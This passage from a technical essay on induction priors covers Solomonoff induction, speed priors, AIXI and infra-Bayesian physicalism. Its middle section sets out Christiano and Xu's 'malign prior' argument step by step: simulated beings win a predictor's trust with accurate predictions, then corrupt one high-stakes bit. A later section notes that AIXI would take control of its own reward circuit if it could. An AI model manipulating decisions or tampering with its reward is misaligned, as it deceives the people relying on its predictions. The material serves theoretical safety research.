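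A single short physical program is enough to show that w is not absurdly small. The program for the world of cells under Rule 30 took 88 bits, so on that machine w is at least 2^(−88) and the loss is at most 88 bits. If vision supplies a million bits a second, it supplies 88 bits in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

The formula also shows what extra weight achieves.

| Starting share of physical programs (w) | Most that M can lose to M_phys | Most that M can lose to M_other |
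|---|---|---|
| 2^(−20) | 20 bits | almost 0 |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.99 | 0.0145 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 1 − 2^(−20) | almost 0 | 20 bits |
| 1 | 0 | no limit from this formula |

A realist who gives physical hypotheses 99% of the prior weight gets nearly all the predictive benefit of excluding the non-physical ones, and risks only about 6.6 bits of extra log loss if the non-physical ones turn out to predict better.

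None of this protects belief in an external world. If the two mixtures always make the same predictions, the physical programs' share stays at w, just as the odds on the unseen moon stayed the same. Someone who starts with w at 2^(−20) would then always give the external world a probability of about one in a million, and their predictions would be no worse. Better forecasts are therefore a poor reason to restrict the prior, and the realist needs a reason that concerns what exists.

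### What a narrow restriction can lose

Suppose the data come from a program that isn't on the realist's list of physical hypotheses. For simplicity, assume that every program on the list prints definite bits and eventually prints one that doesn't match the data.

The weights on the list add up to 1, so for any number B, some finite set of programs holds all but at most 2^(−B) of the weight. Once every program in that set has made a mistake, the remaining programs have a total weight of at most 2^(−B), so M_phys(x) is at most 2^(−B) and the restricted prior has lost at least B bits. Since B can be as large as we like, the loss grows without limit. The loss of the unrestricted prior never exceeds the length of the program that produces the data.

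Adding random worlds to the list doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the list contains pendulums and a world in which the observer watches coin tosses, and the data are the middle column of Rule 30. The data soon eliminate the pendulums, and the coin-toss world assigns each bit a probability of one half. After a million observations, the restricted prior has lost about a million bits and the unrestricted one at most 88.

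Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, discuss Vovk's 1989 prediction method, which has this kind of limit. The user fixes in advance how much of a program the machine may read and how long it may run for data of a given length. The method predicts well if the source fits within those limits, but it can't predict some slower sources. Filan and colleagues point out that the user must choose these limits arbitrarily at the start and can't change them later.

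### Why a broad restriction hardly matters

The definition of a physical hypothesis used here includes worlds that contain computers, and a computer can show an observer any computable stream of bits.

Let p be any program that prints x. Now imagine a world in which a computer runs p and displays the output, one bit at a time, to an observer who sees nothing else. A program for this world contains p, along with code for the laws, the computer, the screen and the observer. Let that extra code take c bits, which is the same for every p. For each program of L bits that prints x, there is then a physical program of L + c bits that also prints x and has 2^(−c) times the weight. Adding up these weights gives

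M_phys(x) ≥ 2^(−c)·M(x),

since rescaling the physical programs' weights to add up to 1 can only increase the left side. In terms of loss,

−log₂ M_phys(x) ≤ −log₂ M(x) + c.

A broad restriction therefore excludes no computable stream and adds at most c bits to the accumulated loss over any length of time. The same argument shows that w is at least 2^(−c) before any data arrive, so the unrestricted prior's accumulated loss can't exceed the restricted prior's by more than c bits either. If c is 10,000 bits, the two losses never differ by more than the amount of data vision delivers in a hundredth of a second.

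The argument has four conditions:

- The laws allow a computer whose memory can grow without limit.
- The class includes worlds in which the computer starts with any program p already stored.
- The bridge rule waits for the next bit, however long the computer takes to produce it.
- A physical program's weight depends only on its length.

If one of these fails, the class may exclude some streams. For example, a deterministic world with a fixed N bits of state has at most 2^N different states, so its output must eventually settle into a repeating cycle. The endless string of binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on never does, so no world of this kind could produce it, and the loss would have no limit. But this would hardly matter to a human, because a world with a few hundred bits of state can count for longer than anyone lives.

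A restriction that excludes some computable streams is dogmatic, because the realist rules out certain sequences of experience before having any experience. A restriction that meets the four conditions has almost no effect on prediction. It still changes what the reasoner believes, though not always in the way the realist hoped.

In the earlier example, a non-physical program is 200 bits shorter than the shortest known physical program with the same predictions. If the computer and screen take 100 bits to describe, a physical hypothesis in which the screen displays the non-physical program's output is 100 bits shorter than ordinary physics. The restricted prior then favours the screen hypothesis by 2^100 to 1. If the computer and screen take 1,000 bits, ordinary physics is 800 bits shorter, and the prior favours it instead. The restriction therefore favours a world of ordinary objects only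 if describing the computer and screen takes more bits than the non-physical program saves. Otherwise, the realist has to believe in an external world that consists of a computer and its display.

### A weight of zero is permanent

Yudkowsky's *Universal prior* (2016) defines a "universal" prior as one that gives a positive probability to every thinkable hypothesis. A prior restricted to physical hypotheses gives all others a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. By contrast, a hypothesis that starts at 2^(−1,000) will reach about even odds if the evidence favours it by 2^1,000 to 1.

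Christiano's blog post *Efficient Induction* shows how easily a restriction on the prior can turn out to be wrong. The usual reason for including all computable hypotheses and nothing else is that the universe has seemed computable for as long as people have studied it. But the universe also seems to be *efficiently* computable, so by the same reasoning one might keep only the hypotheses that small logical circuits can compute. Christiano concedes that this would almost certainly be a mistake, because quantum physics seems to require quantum circuits. He suspects that allowing quantum circuits is the only change needed.

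A commenter adds an earlier example. It once seemed that every computable function might be "primitive recursive", which roughly means that a program can compute it using only loops whose length is fixed before they start. A prior restricted to such functions would have excluded the Ackermann function, which people can compute but which grows too fast to be primitive recursive.

The possibility of another revolution in physics is therefore a strong reason to give physical hypotheses extra weight rather than give all others zero weight. This reason applies mainly to narrow restrictions, because under a broad one, a physical hypothesis with a computer and a screen can match any prediction the excluded hypotheses make, so no observation would be hard to accommodate.

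### No procedure for sorting programs

Restricting the prior also requires deciding which programs are physical, and no general procedure can do this, even with a precise definition. Given any program r, we can write a new program that first runs r without printing anything. If r finishes, the new program simulates a pendulum and prints what an observer sees. The new program is physical only if r finishes, so a procedure that could always recognise physical programs could also determine whether any given program finishes, which no procedure can do.

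The unrestricted prior is uncomputable for a similar reason, so a realist might accept this as one more idealisation. But a computer can approximate the unrestricted prior with the programs it has found so far. It can't approximate the restricted prior this way, because a program that has followed fixed laws for a billion steps may break them at the next one.

The realist could avoid sorting hypotheses by requiring each one to describe a world. *Efficient Induction* proposes a format in which one program produces an initial state of N bits and another produces a circuit. At each step, the circuit turns the state into K bits of observation and N bits of new state. Christiano first considers writing out the state and the circuit in full, but the length of a hypothesis would then grow with the size of its universe. A short program can avoid this by applying one simple rule at every point in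 space.

Every hypothesis in this form has a state and a law, but it need not be physical in any interesting sense. The state could be a stored list of observations and a counter, and the circuit could print the next item and add 1 to the counter, which would make the hypothesis a verbatim list in the form of a world. To exclude it, the realist would still need a definition of "physical" and a way to check programs against it. A definition in terms of physics would run into Hempel's dilemma.

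### Simulations in a simpler universe

Even a perfect test for physical programs would let in worlds that contain ours as a simulation. Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid, could be one of them. Each cell is alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. With the right starting pattern, the grid can run any computer program, so in principle it could simulate our physics. Program length doesn't depend on running time, so the simulation could begin after 10^1,000 steps without making the program much longer.

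*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) estimates the length of a program for a Game of Life universe in which intelligent beings appear. On a machine suited to the Game of Life, the rules take about 4 bytes, an eight-by-eight starting pattern takes another 8, and an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals takes about 2. Xu rounds the total to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. By comparison, Hutter's figure for our physics is 160,000 bits.

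That leaves almost 160,000 bits to specify where on the grid our experiences occur. If the grid ran every possible program without favouring any, finding the one for our physics would take about as many bits as writing that program out. The Game of Life therefore has an advantage only if something in it makes simulations of our world unusually easy to find, such as inhabitants with a reason to run them.

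If the shortest program that printed someone's observations simulated the laws of physics on a grid of cells, and they read that program as a description of reality, they would conclude that there was a grid beneath the laws of physics. They could conclude this even in an ordinary universe with no grid, because a program that simulated the laws directly would print the same observations.

A prior restricted to physical hypotheses can't exclude a simulation run in the Game of Life, since the Game of Life has states, laws and a great deal of unobserved activity. The realist could add a rule against simulations, but our own physics allows computers, and perhaps computers that simulate people, so the rule would exclude some of what an ordinary physical theory permits. A realist who agrees with Chalmers that simulated tables are tables might not want the rule, unless the simulators intended to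 interfere with the people inside.

### Simulators with plans of their own

In 2016 Christiano argued that the Solomonoff prior may be "malign": beings inside some of its programs could manipulate the predictions of anyone who used it. Xu illustrates the idea with an invented programming language in which the programmer must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to put an ordinary program inside quotation marks and add a command to run it. In the same way, the shortest program for our data might simulate a simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate us.

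The argument proceeds in steps:

1. Some very short programs compute universes in which beings with goals evolve.
2. Some of these beings discover that their laws are simple, and realise that programs reading bits from their universe have a lot of weight in the Solomonoff prior.
3. They work out who uses the prior to make important decisions in other universes, and what data those users have seen.
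4. They write the same data in a place that a short program would read, such as a cell near the grid's starting pattern, and continue with accurate predictions.
5. When an important decision depends on the next bit, they write whatever leads to the result they want.

Suppose the beings' programs have 99% of the weight and all print the wrong bit at the crucial moment. The reasoner gives 1% probability to the bit that arrives and loses 6.6 bits. The mistake eliminates those programs, leaving all the weight to programs that predicted correctly. The bound on total loss still holds, but it doesn't limit the harm from a decision that depended on that one bit.

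The beings' programs compete with an honest program that computes our universe and locates the user's data in it. Xu thinks they could do well because the beings can concentrate on the users who matter to them. He guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a machine that gives the beings a large weight, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these factors come to about 30 to 40 bits. Xu doesn't claim to be very certain of the figures, and nobody knows how many bits the honest program needs for the same purpose.

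A reviewer of Xu's post argues that the beings gain a larger advantage from the bridge rule. An honest program needs this rule to translate the state of a particular device or brain in our universe into observed bits. The beings can do the translation themselves and write the resulting bits in the simplest place they control, so a program that reads their universe hardly needs a bridge rule. If the honest rule takes a million bits, the beings save nearly all of them. The reviewer concludes that a robust defence probably has to abandon hypotheses stated in terms of the reasoner's own observations, as infra-Bayesian physicalism aims to do.

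Restricting the prior to physical hypotheses makes this problem slightly worse. The beings' universes are physical, so they stay in the prior, and removing the non-physical programs that compete with them can only increase their share of the weight.

Xu considers three objections. The first is that a program that predicts correctly and then switches to false predictions might be longer than one that always predicts correctly, because it needs an instruction to switch. But the switch takes no extra code if the beings decide on it themselves. The second is that beings with different goals might cancel one another out, but the weights fall so steeply with program length that one simple universe could dominate. The third is that simulating other universes might take more resources than the beings are willing to use. Xu answers that the resources needed are largely fixed and the beings could influence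 many universes, though he regards this as an empirical question. This reply is weak if users' decisions depend on fine details of history, since each of them would then need a very precise simulation.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) led to a discussion about whether such beings could understand the prior well enough to manipulate it. One participant argued that they would have to understand it with far less computing power than it takes to use it. Another replied that algorithms for the same problem nearly always vary widely in efficiency, so the beings need only a more efficient one than the user has. That reply is plausible for a practical approximation to the Solomonoff prior. The exact prior is uncomputable, so nobody inside a computable universe could work out all its predictions, but the beings might still guess the few they cared about.

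A different reply is that no attack takes place. If a good method of reasoning gives substantial weight to the possibility that simulators will interfere, perhaps we should expect interference. Wyeth (2025) reports in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* having held this view and then partly given it up. The reply is fair for someone who thinks that program length measures how likely a world is to exist. Someone who doubts this has no reason to expect interference from simulators in the Game of Life merely because its rules are short.

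Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that Solomonoff induction isn't essential to the malign-prior argument and that a more general argument can replace that part. If that is right, no change to the prior's list of programs will remove the problem. The malign-prior argument depends on a long chain of guesses about what unknown beings would want and be able to do. But it requires only one sufficiently simple universe in which those guesses all hold, and a restriction to physical hypotheses would not exclude that universe.

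### Charging for computing time

Simulated universes do well partly because running time is free. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that the Solomonoff prior gives a high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposed a prior that favours fast programs. Filan and colleagues define a related version,

S(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) ÷ t(p, x),

where the sum runs over the programs p that print x, |p| is the program's length and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. Each doubling of the running time costs as much as one extra bit of program. Schmidhuber's own version is roughly the same, except that it counts each bit of length twice.

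The effect on prediction is mild if the data are easy to compute. Suppose that a program of L bits takes n² steps to print the first n bits. That program's term in the sum is enough to guarantee that the total loss is at most L + 2 log₂ n. Unlike under the Solomonoff prior, the loss can keep growing, but very slowly. For eighty years of data at a million bits a second, the 2 log₂ n term is about 102 bits. Filan and colleagues also prove a bound for random sources whose probabilities can be estimated efficiently.

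In exchange, the speed priors are computable, although not quickly. Filan and colleagues show why with an argument like Putnam's. If an algorithm could compute such a prior in polynomial time (roughly, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length), another algorithm could efficiently produce a sequence that always contradicted the prior's predictions. But the prior makes few mistakes on any sequence a program can produce efficiently, so no such algorithm exists.

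The penalty alone is too small to exclude the Game of Life. If a Game of Life program for our data were 100,000 bits shorter than a program for ordinary physics, it would still get more weight unless it took more than 2^100,000 (about 10^30,000) times as many steps. Xu thinks the speed prior might reduce the influence of simulated beings, because they need time to evolve, learn their laws and simulate other universes, but that a universe with very fast beings could still dominate.

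The penalty may also count against our own physics. General methods for simulating quantum systems on an ordinary computer take about twice as long for each additional two-state particle, so a simulation of 10^80 such particles would carry a penalty of about 10^80 bits. A verbatim list of everything a person sees in eighty years takes only 2.5 × 10^15 bits, so the speed prior would favour the list. A commenter on *Efficient Induction* concludes that the amount of computation physics requires flatly refutes the speed prior.

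That goes too far, since a program might predict the data from approximations without computing every particle. But such a program leaves out most of the world, and the speed prior favours it for that reason. The speed prior is therefore a poor fit for a realist who believes that unseen cats and distant galaxies go on existing, because it penalises hypotheses for computing them. Using a quantum computer as the standard, as *Efficient Induction* suggests, removes the exponential penalty, but unobserved activity still counts against a hypothesis.

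Schmidhuber treats the speed prior as a claim about the universe as well as a tool for prediction. On the website Serious Science, he notes that no physical evidence contradicts the assumption that a finite program can compute the universe's entire history. He then assumes that the speed prior, or another prior that it dominates, gives the probability of each such program.

*Efficient Induction* also considers excluding slow hypotheses, because nobody can use them to make predictions. Christiano rejects this because it effectively limits the size of the universe. A commenter on Wyeth's post still prefers to reason with programs below a fixed length and running time. This predictor does at most about K bits worse than any program within those limits, where K is that program's length. The restriction is narrow, so the predictor could fail on data from a slower source. But unlike a restriction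 to physical hypotheses, it can be implemented, because anyone can measure a program's length and stop it when its time runs out.

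## Priors for agents that are part of the world

The arguments so far have mostly assumed a reasoner that only receives bits and predicts the next one. People and robots also act, and the things they predict can damage, repair or destroy them. Because they are made of matter, they have to predict what will happen to that matter, including the part that makes the predictions. This gives them a reason to favour physical hypotheses that doesn't depend on how sure anyone is that ordinary objects such as tables exist.

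### AIXI and the boundary around it

AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent, which adds choices to Solomonoff induction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes it as an agent for the general reinforcement learning problem, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act in an unfamiliar environment. At each step AIXI outputs an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are programs that read its actions and print its percepts. If the actions so far are a₁…aₜ, the percepts e₁…eₜ have the weight

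ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over the programs p that print those percepts when they read those actions. AIXI considers every plan up to some time limit, using these weights, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward.

Suppose AIXI has one action left and only two programs still fit its past, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The first gives 1 point for pressing the left button and nothing for pressing the right. The second gives nothing for the left button and 3 points for the right. The shorter program has 80% of the weight, so the expected reward is 0.8 points for the left button and 0.6 for the right, and AIXI presses the left.

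In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating the player. They call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate. The environment can send AIXI unfavourable observations, but no program AIXI considers can overwrite the rule by which it chooses actions.

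An agent that assumes it will always choose its actions freely can make bad choices. Suppose a robot can get 5 points by accepting a new chip that will make it press the left button for ever. For the next ten steps, the right button gives 1 point per press and the left gives nothing. If the robot assumes it will still choose freely with the chip, it calculates 5 + 10 = 15 points for accepting and 10 for refusing, so it accepts and gets only 5 points.

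AIXI could represent the chip's effect indirectly, with a program that ignores AIXI's actions after the chip is installed and outputs the reward for pressing the left button. If the robot has never had such a chip, this program fits its past no better than one without the special rule for the chip, and it is longer. The rule adds no bits only if it follows from something the program already computes, such as the robot's wiring. A program that computes the robot as a physical object would therefore help AIXI predict the chip's effect.

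### The anvil problem

In the usual illustration of this difficulty, AIXI runs on a robot's computer and considers dropping an anvil on that computer to see what happens. A person would know that the anvil would destroy the computer and end AIXI's experiments. AIXI's hypotheses concern its percepts, which don't include its own destruction.

The mathematics allows a program to stop printing, which is the nearest equivalent to the agent's destruction, but this represents only the end of the messages. AIXI's calculations never include the agent that chooses actions among the objects an anvil could hit.

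Experience can't easily correct this. Suppose an instruction to stop printing when the anvil lands takes 20 bits. Programs with and without that instruction both fit everything the robot has seen, because nothing has ever crushed it. The robot therefore gives odds of about a million to one that its percepts will continue. Only being crushed would provide evidence against this, and the robot would then no longer be able to learn.

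A defender of AIXI can reply that it can avoid the anvil without a concept of death, as long as it predicts that the camera will show black and the reward will be zero forever once the anvil lands. If the robot normally earns 1 point per step, it would lose 100 points over the first hundred steps after that, which is reason enough to leave the anvil alone.

However, the reply depends on how the designers chose the rewards. If the robot normally earns −1 per step, a hundred ordinary steps total −100 and a hundred zeros total 0, so dropping the anvil looks like the better plan. The data also don't show what the bridge rule would output for a crushed camera. A rule that reads the voltage at a fixed point in the machine might keep reading the voltage there after the camera is crushed, even if that point is now inside the anvil.

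Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, considers whether training could help. The piece is a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI, and it traces the difficulty to the boundary between agent and environment, not to AIXI's uncomputability. Bensinger points out that learning from rewards is less reliable when a single act can bring instant death. Xia replies that AIXI could learn an accurate model of its own body if trainers made many barely safe changes to its hardware. For example, they could put a magnet on one of its fuses and point out that its right arm has slowed down. However, AIXI can learn from a slowed arm only because it still receives percepts afterwards, and it would receive none if its computer were crushed. Trainers can also warn only of dangers they already know about.

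People learn to avoid dying without having experienced death, by seeing what happens to others. AIXI could likewise watch anvils crush other robots, but to apply the lesson to itself, it needs a program in which its own percepts come from a similar robot under the same laws. A physical hypothesis has this form, because its locator picks out one camera among many objects that anvils can crush. A program that contains only regularities among percepts needs a separate rule for what happens when an anvil crushes AIXI's own camera.

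This is a good argument for giving physical hypotheses substantial weight, but it doesn't show that AIXI would drop the anvil. If the shortest programs for its percepts compute a world, AIXI will favour them even with an unrestricted prior. It might then predict most of what an anvil would do to the robot, but it would still lack an accurate account of where its choices come from, since every program receives them from outside.

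### Putting the agent inside its own hypotheses

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) named the problem of designing a reasoner without this boundary "naturalized induction". The simplest approach is to treat actions as more data to explain. Wyeth and Hutter study a version they call joint AIXI, which applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole history of actions and percepts as a single string. One program can then compute a world, the agent's body in it, and what the body does and senses.

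Wyeth and Hutter's first result is that joint AIXI can fail to learn a simple environment. Each percept in this environment repeats the action before it, so the string consists of pairs such as 00 or 11. Ordinary AIXI has a short program that copies the action, and it learns the rule whatever actions it takes. For some uncomputable sequence of actions, however, joint AIXI's probability for the correct percept falls short of 100% by a fixed margin infinitely often.

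Their second result fixes this failure. If we divide joint AIXI's probabilities for 0 and 1 by their sum, as Müller does, it eventually learns every deterministic environment in which the percepts never run out. Together, the two results imply that the missing probability in the copying example belongs to programs that stop printing, so joint AIXI keeps assigning it to the possibility that the data are about to end, not to the wrong percept.

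It isn't clear how much either result matters in practice. The first assumes an adversary picks the sequence of actions, which joint AIXI might never choose itself. The second probably doesn't extend to environments that involve chance, though this is still open. Joint AIXI also treats its own actions as evidence, so programs that give those actions high probability gain weight as descriptions of the environment.

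Joint AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the programs on its list computes its choices exactly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related problem for ordinary AIXI. If an AIXI's environment contains another AIXI, that environment isn't in the class the first AIXI considers.

Wyeth and Hutter think highly of an earlier solution from MIRI, which uses a "reflective oracle". An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, and a reflective one also answers questions about machines that consult it. An AIXI with such an oracle is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include agents like itself. An algorithm can approximate this version of AIXI more closely the longer it runs. But this version assumes unlimited computing power, so it doesn't clearly account for an agent that improves its own hardware.

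These proposals change how the agent represents itself. They don't require its hypotheses to describe a physical world, since a program can print actions and percepts without computing anything else.

### Weighing worlds that contain an observer

Another proposal, the embedded prior, assigns weights to whole worlds, based on the length of the program for each world's laws. It then discards every world that contains no observer. The reasoner can rule out those worlds before looking at any other evidence, because it knows that it exists.

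This example uses four invented worlds and assumes that AIXI's program for each of the last two needs an extra 200 bits for a locator and a bridge rule.

| World | Bits for laws | Observer? | Share under the embedded prior | AIXI's program | Share under AIXI's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank for ever | 10 | No | 0 | 10 bits | Almost 100% |
| Growing crystals | 60 | No | 0 | 90 bits | 2^(−80) |
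| Physics that allows life | 300 | Yes | 99.9% | 500 bits | 2^(−490) |
| The same with an extra force | 310 | Yes | 0.1% | 510 bits | 2^(−500) |

Before its first percept, AIXI is almost certain that it will see nothing but blankness, whereas the embedded prior assigns almost all its probability to worlds with life. Defenders of the embedded prior count this in its favour, because our laws of physics seem to take at least tens or hundreds of bits to specify. That length would be surprising if the simplest environment were the most likely one, but it may be close to the minimum for a world with an observer.

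Data soon remove the difference. Someone who uses the embedded prior still has to locate the observer and translate physical states into percepts. If that takes the same 200 bits, AIXI's total loss is about 300 bits greater, and vision supplies that many bits in less than a thousandth of a second.

The embedded prior also gives too much weight to worlds that run every possible program. A program that runs all programs in turn might take only 40 bits, and its world contains every observer that a computer can produce. The prior would favour this world over our physics by 2^260 to 1. Like any multiverse, it yields no predictions without a locator, and adding one removes most of the difference between the embedded prior and Solomonoff induction.

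Requiring a world to contain an observer does not exclude idealism, or even solipsism. A world that consists of a single mind contains an observer, so it stays in the prior if its laws are short. The embedded prior favours worlds that contain observers, and whether those worlds are physical depends on what counts as an observer.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, go further and remove the agent's point of view from its hypotheses. One of their reasons is a thought experiment in which someone throws a towel over a robot's camera, and every pixel turns black for the first time. The robot might suppose the laws of physics have changed, since "when every pixel is black" is a short condition to add to a program. But in a description of the whole world, the camera is one complicated object among many, so a law that mentions it would be very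 long.

If the condition takes 15 bits to specify, all the programs that attach some exception to it have a combined weight of at most about 2^(−15), or 1 in 33,000, of the ordinary program's weight. Under a prior over worlds, specifying the camera might take 1,000 bits, which would reduce the figure to 2^(−1,000). A risk of 1 in 33,000 won't stop the robot from acting, but it is far too high for a change in the laws of physics.

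Another of their reasons is that AIXI takes its own existence for granted, so it has no need to explain it. For us, the theory of evolution gains support from explaining why we exist, and it also helps us predict that overusing antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. AIXI could still learn about evolution from fossils and bacteria, but it couldn't count its own existence as further evidence.

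Infra-Bayesianism addresses a weakness in ordinary Bayesian learning. A reasoner inside the world is smaller than the world, so it can't have a complete description of the world. In an interview with Filan on episode 14 of the podcast AXRP, Kosoy imagines a sequence whose even bits follow a rule while its odd bits behave in a way that no hypothesis in the prior captures. The odd bits can stop a Bayesian from learning the rule for the even ones. An infra-Bayesian reasoner can leave the odd bits unspecified because it works with a set of probability distributions. It judges each plan by the distribution in the set under which that plan does worst.

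A hypothesis in their theory is a joint belief about the state or history of the physical universe and the output of every program in some large collection. Each hypothesis has its own set of possible physical states, so one can use particles and another quantum fields. Program outputs are included because an agent often doesn't know what a long program will print. A hypothesis can connect the physical universe to these outputs, for instance by implying that the digit on a certain screen is the output of program r.

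The next step, the bridge transform, determines which programs a universe runs. For a program r, it compares how the universe would look if r output 0 with how it would look if r output 1. If the two cases look completely different, the universe is running r. If they look the same, the universe needn't be running r, because nothing depends on r's output. If they partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability that the universe is running r.

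| Screen | Chance of showing 1 if r outputs 0 | Chance of showing 1 if r outputs 1 | Lowest probability that the universe runs r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| Disconnected | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The comparison makes sense only if the agent leaves r's output open. With ordinary probabilities, the transform gives the unhelpful result that almost every program is always running.

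The agent then finds itself by looking for its own source code. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, it considers what its program would do with a red room as input, for example raise its left hand or its right. If the universe would look different depending on which hand the program raises, the universe is running that program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts a red room. Finally, the agent picks the plan with the lowest expected loss in the worst case. It takes responsibility only for choices that follow from a continuous series of real memories, because otherwise it could never trust its memory enough to learn.

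This replaces the locator and the bridge rule with a single test that uses the agent's own code. It also makes the number of copies irrelevant, so the million people in identical white rooms would count as one. Kosoy asks whether two servers in one room count as two copies, and whether a single computer that calculates every byte twice also counts as two. Since there is no clear place to draw the line, the theory depends only on whether the universe runs the program on a given input.

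Kosoy and Appel claim that their hypotheses avoid the extra bits that a bridge rule adds. This is plausible but hard to check, because a hypothesis still has to connect physical states with the outputs of programs, and that connection might take as many bits. When Filan asked how hard the connection is to specify, Kosoy answered that the prior starts with every possible connection and the evidence narrows them down. But Kosoy and Appel list a natural version of the Solomonoff prior for such hypotheses among their open problems, and without one, nobody can compare the lengths of these hypotheses with the lengths of those that use a bridge rule.

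Proponents of physicalist priors argue that their framework isn't redundant, even though Solomonoff's prior M dominates every computable prior. A physicalist agent's prior refers to the agent's own source code, and AIXI has no finite code to refer to. A very capable computable agent might have long code, so AIXI-style reasoning would need a lot of data to catch up with it. Kosoy later added that an agent with a powerful enough external computer might discover physicalism unaided.

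The framework also weakens the malign-prior argument, in which hypotheses about simulators gain weight because programs can read the simulators' messages with a very short bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel expect that such attacks will remain possible, but that malign hypotheses will lose their overwhelming advantage. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would tend to agree with one another. If so, an AI would not conclude that it lives in a simulation when its makers, with the same evidence, would not.

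The theorems are narrower than these claims. Kosoy and Appel prove that the bridge transform always exists, that it leaves the original belief about physics and programs intact, and that a more detailed description of the universe never loses information about which programs are running. They also prove that, under certain conditions, their method agrees with the usual calculation when an agent has a fixed boundary around it. These results apply to finite sets of states and programs. Kosoy told Filan that the article proves no bounds on how much the agent can lose while it learns, and such bounds are the main attraction of Solomonoff induction.

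### The monotonicity principle

Under this theory, strangely, an agent that judges plans by the worst case can't usefully prefer that a program not run. The bridge transform can establish that a universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because a finer description of the universe might always reveal more computation, perhaps beneath the level of quantum fields. The agent must therefore assume that any program it dislikes might be running no matter what the agent does. Kosoy and Appel call the resulting rule, that running more programs can never make things worse, the monotonicity principle.

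Suppose an agent has only two possible experiences, a red room and a green room. Write L for the loss in each case, so that lower is better. The principle requires

L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both),

and the same with green in place of red. The agent can prefer green to red, but it can't prefer seeing only green to seeing both. For an agent that cares only about its own experience, death is the worst possible outcome and an extra copy never does harm. For one that cares about the world, nothing is worse than the end of everything, and no additional world can be bad, however much suffering it contains.

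Most people would reject this principle, since they can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel call the situation odd and consider several responses: humans may not be perfect physicalists, something may be wrong with the theory, or we may have to accept the principle. They also suggest that people who don't rank death as the worst outcome may give some probability to an afterlife. One simple repair would remove the principle but spoil the theorems about more detailed descriptions. In a review a year later, Kosoy still knew of no solution that didn't require accepting something philosophically strange, but according to a later note on the list of open problems, there seem to be ways to avoid the principle.

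### Caring about things nobody observes

Hypotheses that make identical predictions can still differ in ways that matter to an agent's goals. AIXI's reward is part of its percepts, so if two programs predict the same percepts, it doesn't matter to AIXI whether one computes a distant person's suffering and the other leaves the person out. If AIXI found that it could control its reward circuit directly, its goal would give it no reason not to. Kosoy observes that people care about suffering they never see, and that an agent built to make paperclips might want paperclips it will never see.

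Consider a robot whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips that exist. It can put 100 in a warehouse that nobody will ever open, or one on the table in front of its camera. Program W continues to compute the warehouse's contents after the doors close. Program V stops computing them at that point but outputs the same percepts. If V is 20 bits shorter, and the robot treats both programs as descriptions of what exists, the expected number of paperclips from using the warehouse is about 100 × 2^(−20), or 0.0001. The robot therefore puts one paperclip on the table, and it will get no later evidence that this was a mistake.

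The realist therefore has a practical reason to care about the weights of programs that always make the same predictions. This is a reason to include unobserved things and give them enough weight, but it is not evidence that they exist. It also does not always support a restriction, because an agent that cares only about external things can ignore hypotheses that contain none. If the robot's other hypothesis were a bare regularity among percepts, with no real paperclips, both choices would be worth zero under it. The comparison would then depend entirely on W, where the warehouse is better by 100 to 1, however little weight W had.

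In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent cares about which computations the universe runs. To want paperclips, it needs a model of physics that defines "paperclip", and then wants the universe to run computations of that model with many paperclips in them. The agent values a simulated paperclip as much as any other. Chalmers might welcome this, but someone who wants their daughter to have a house that isn't simulated may not. The agent also can't prefer a quantum universe that simulates a classical one to a classical universe that simulates a quantum one.

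Any such agent needs some general idea of what a world can contain, and its designers can make that idea too narrow. Designers around 1900, for example, might have thought it safe to build in the assumption that everything consists of atoms. That assumption would have permanently ruled out quantum fields, as would a prior restricted to Newtonian particles. The designers would have done better to make the assumption a hypothesis that the agent could give up.

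Kosoy and Appel let each hypothesis specify its own physical states, while the goals refer to computations. The designers still have to choose definitions. For an agent that values diamonds, they could define diamonds by their hardness and chemistry or by their quantum structure. These definitions may cover the same stones in our universe but different ones in another, and Kosoy and Appel say there is no single right choice.
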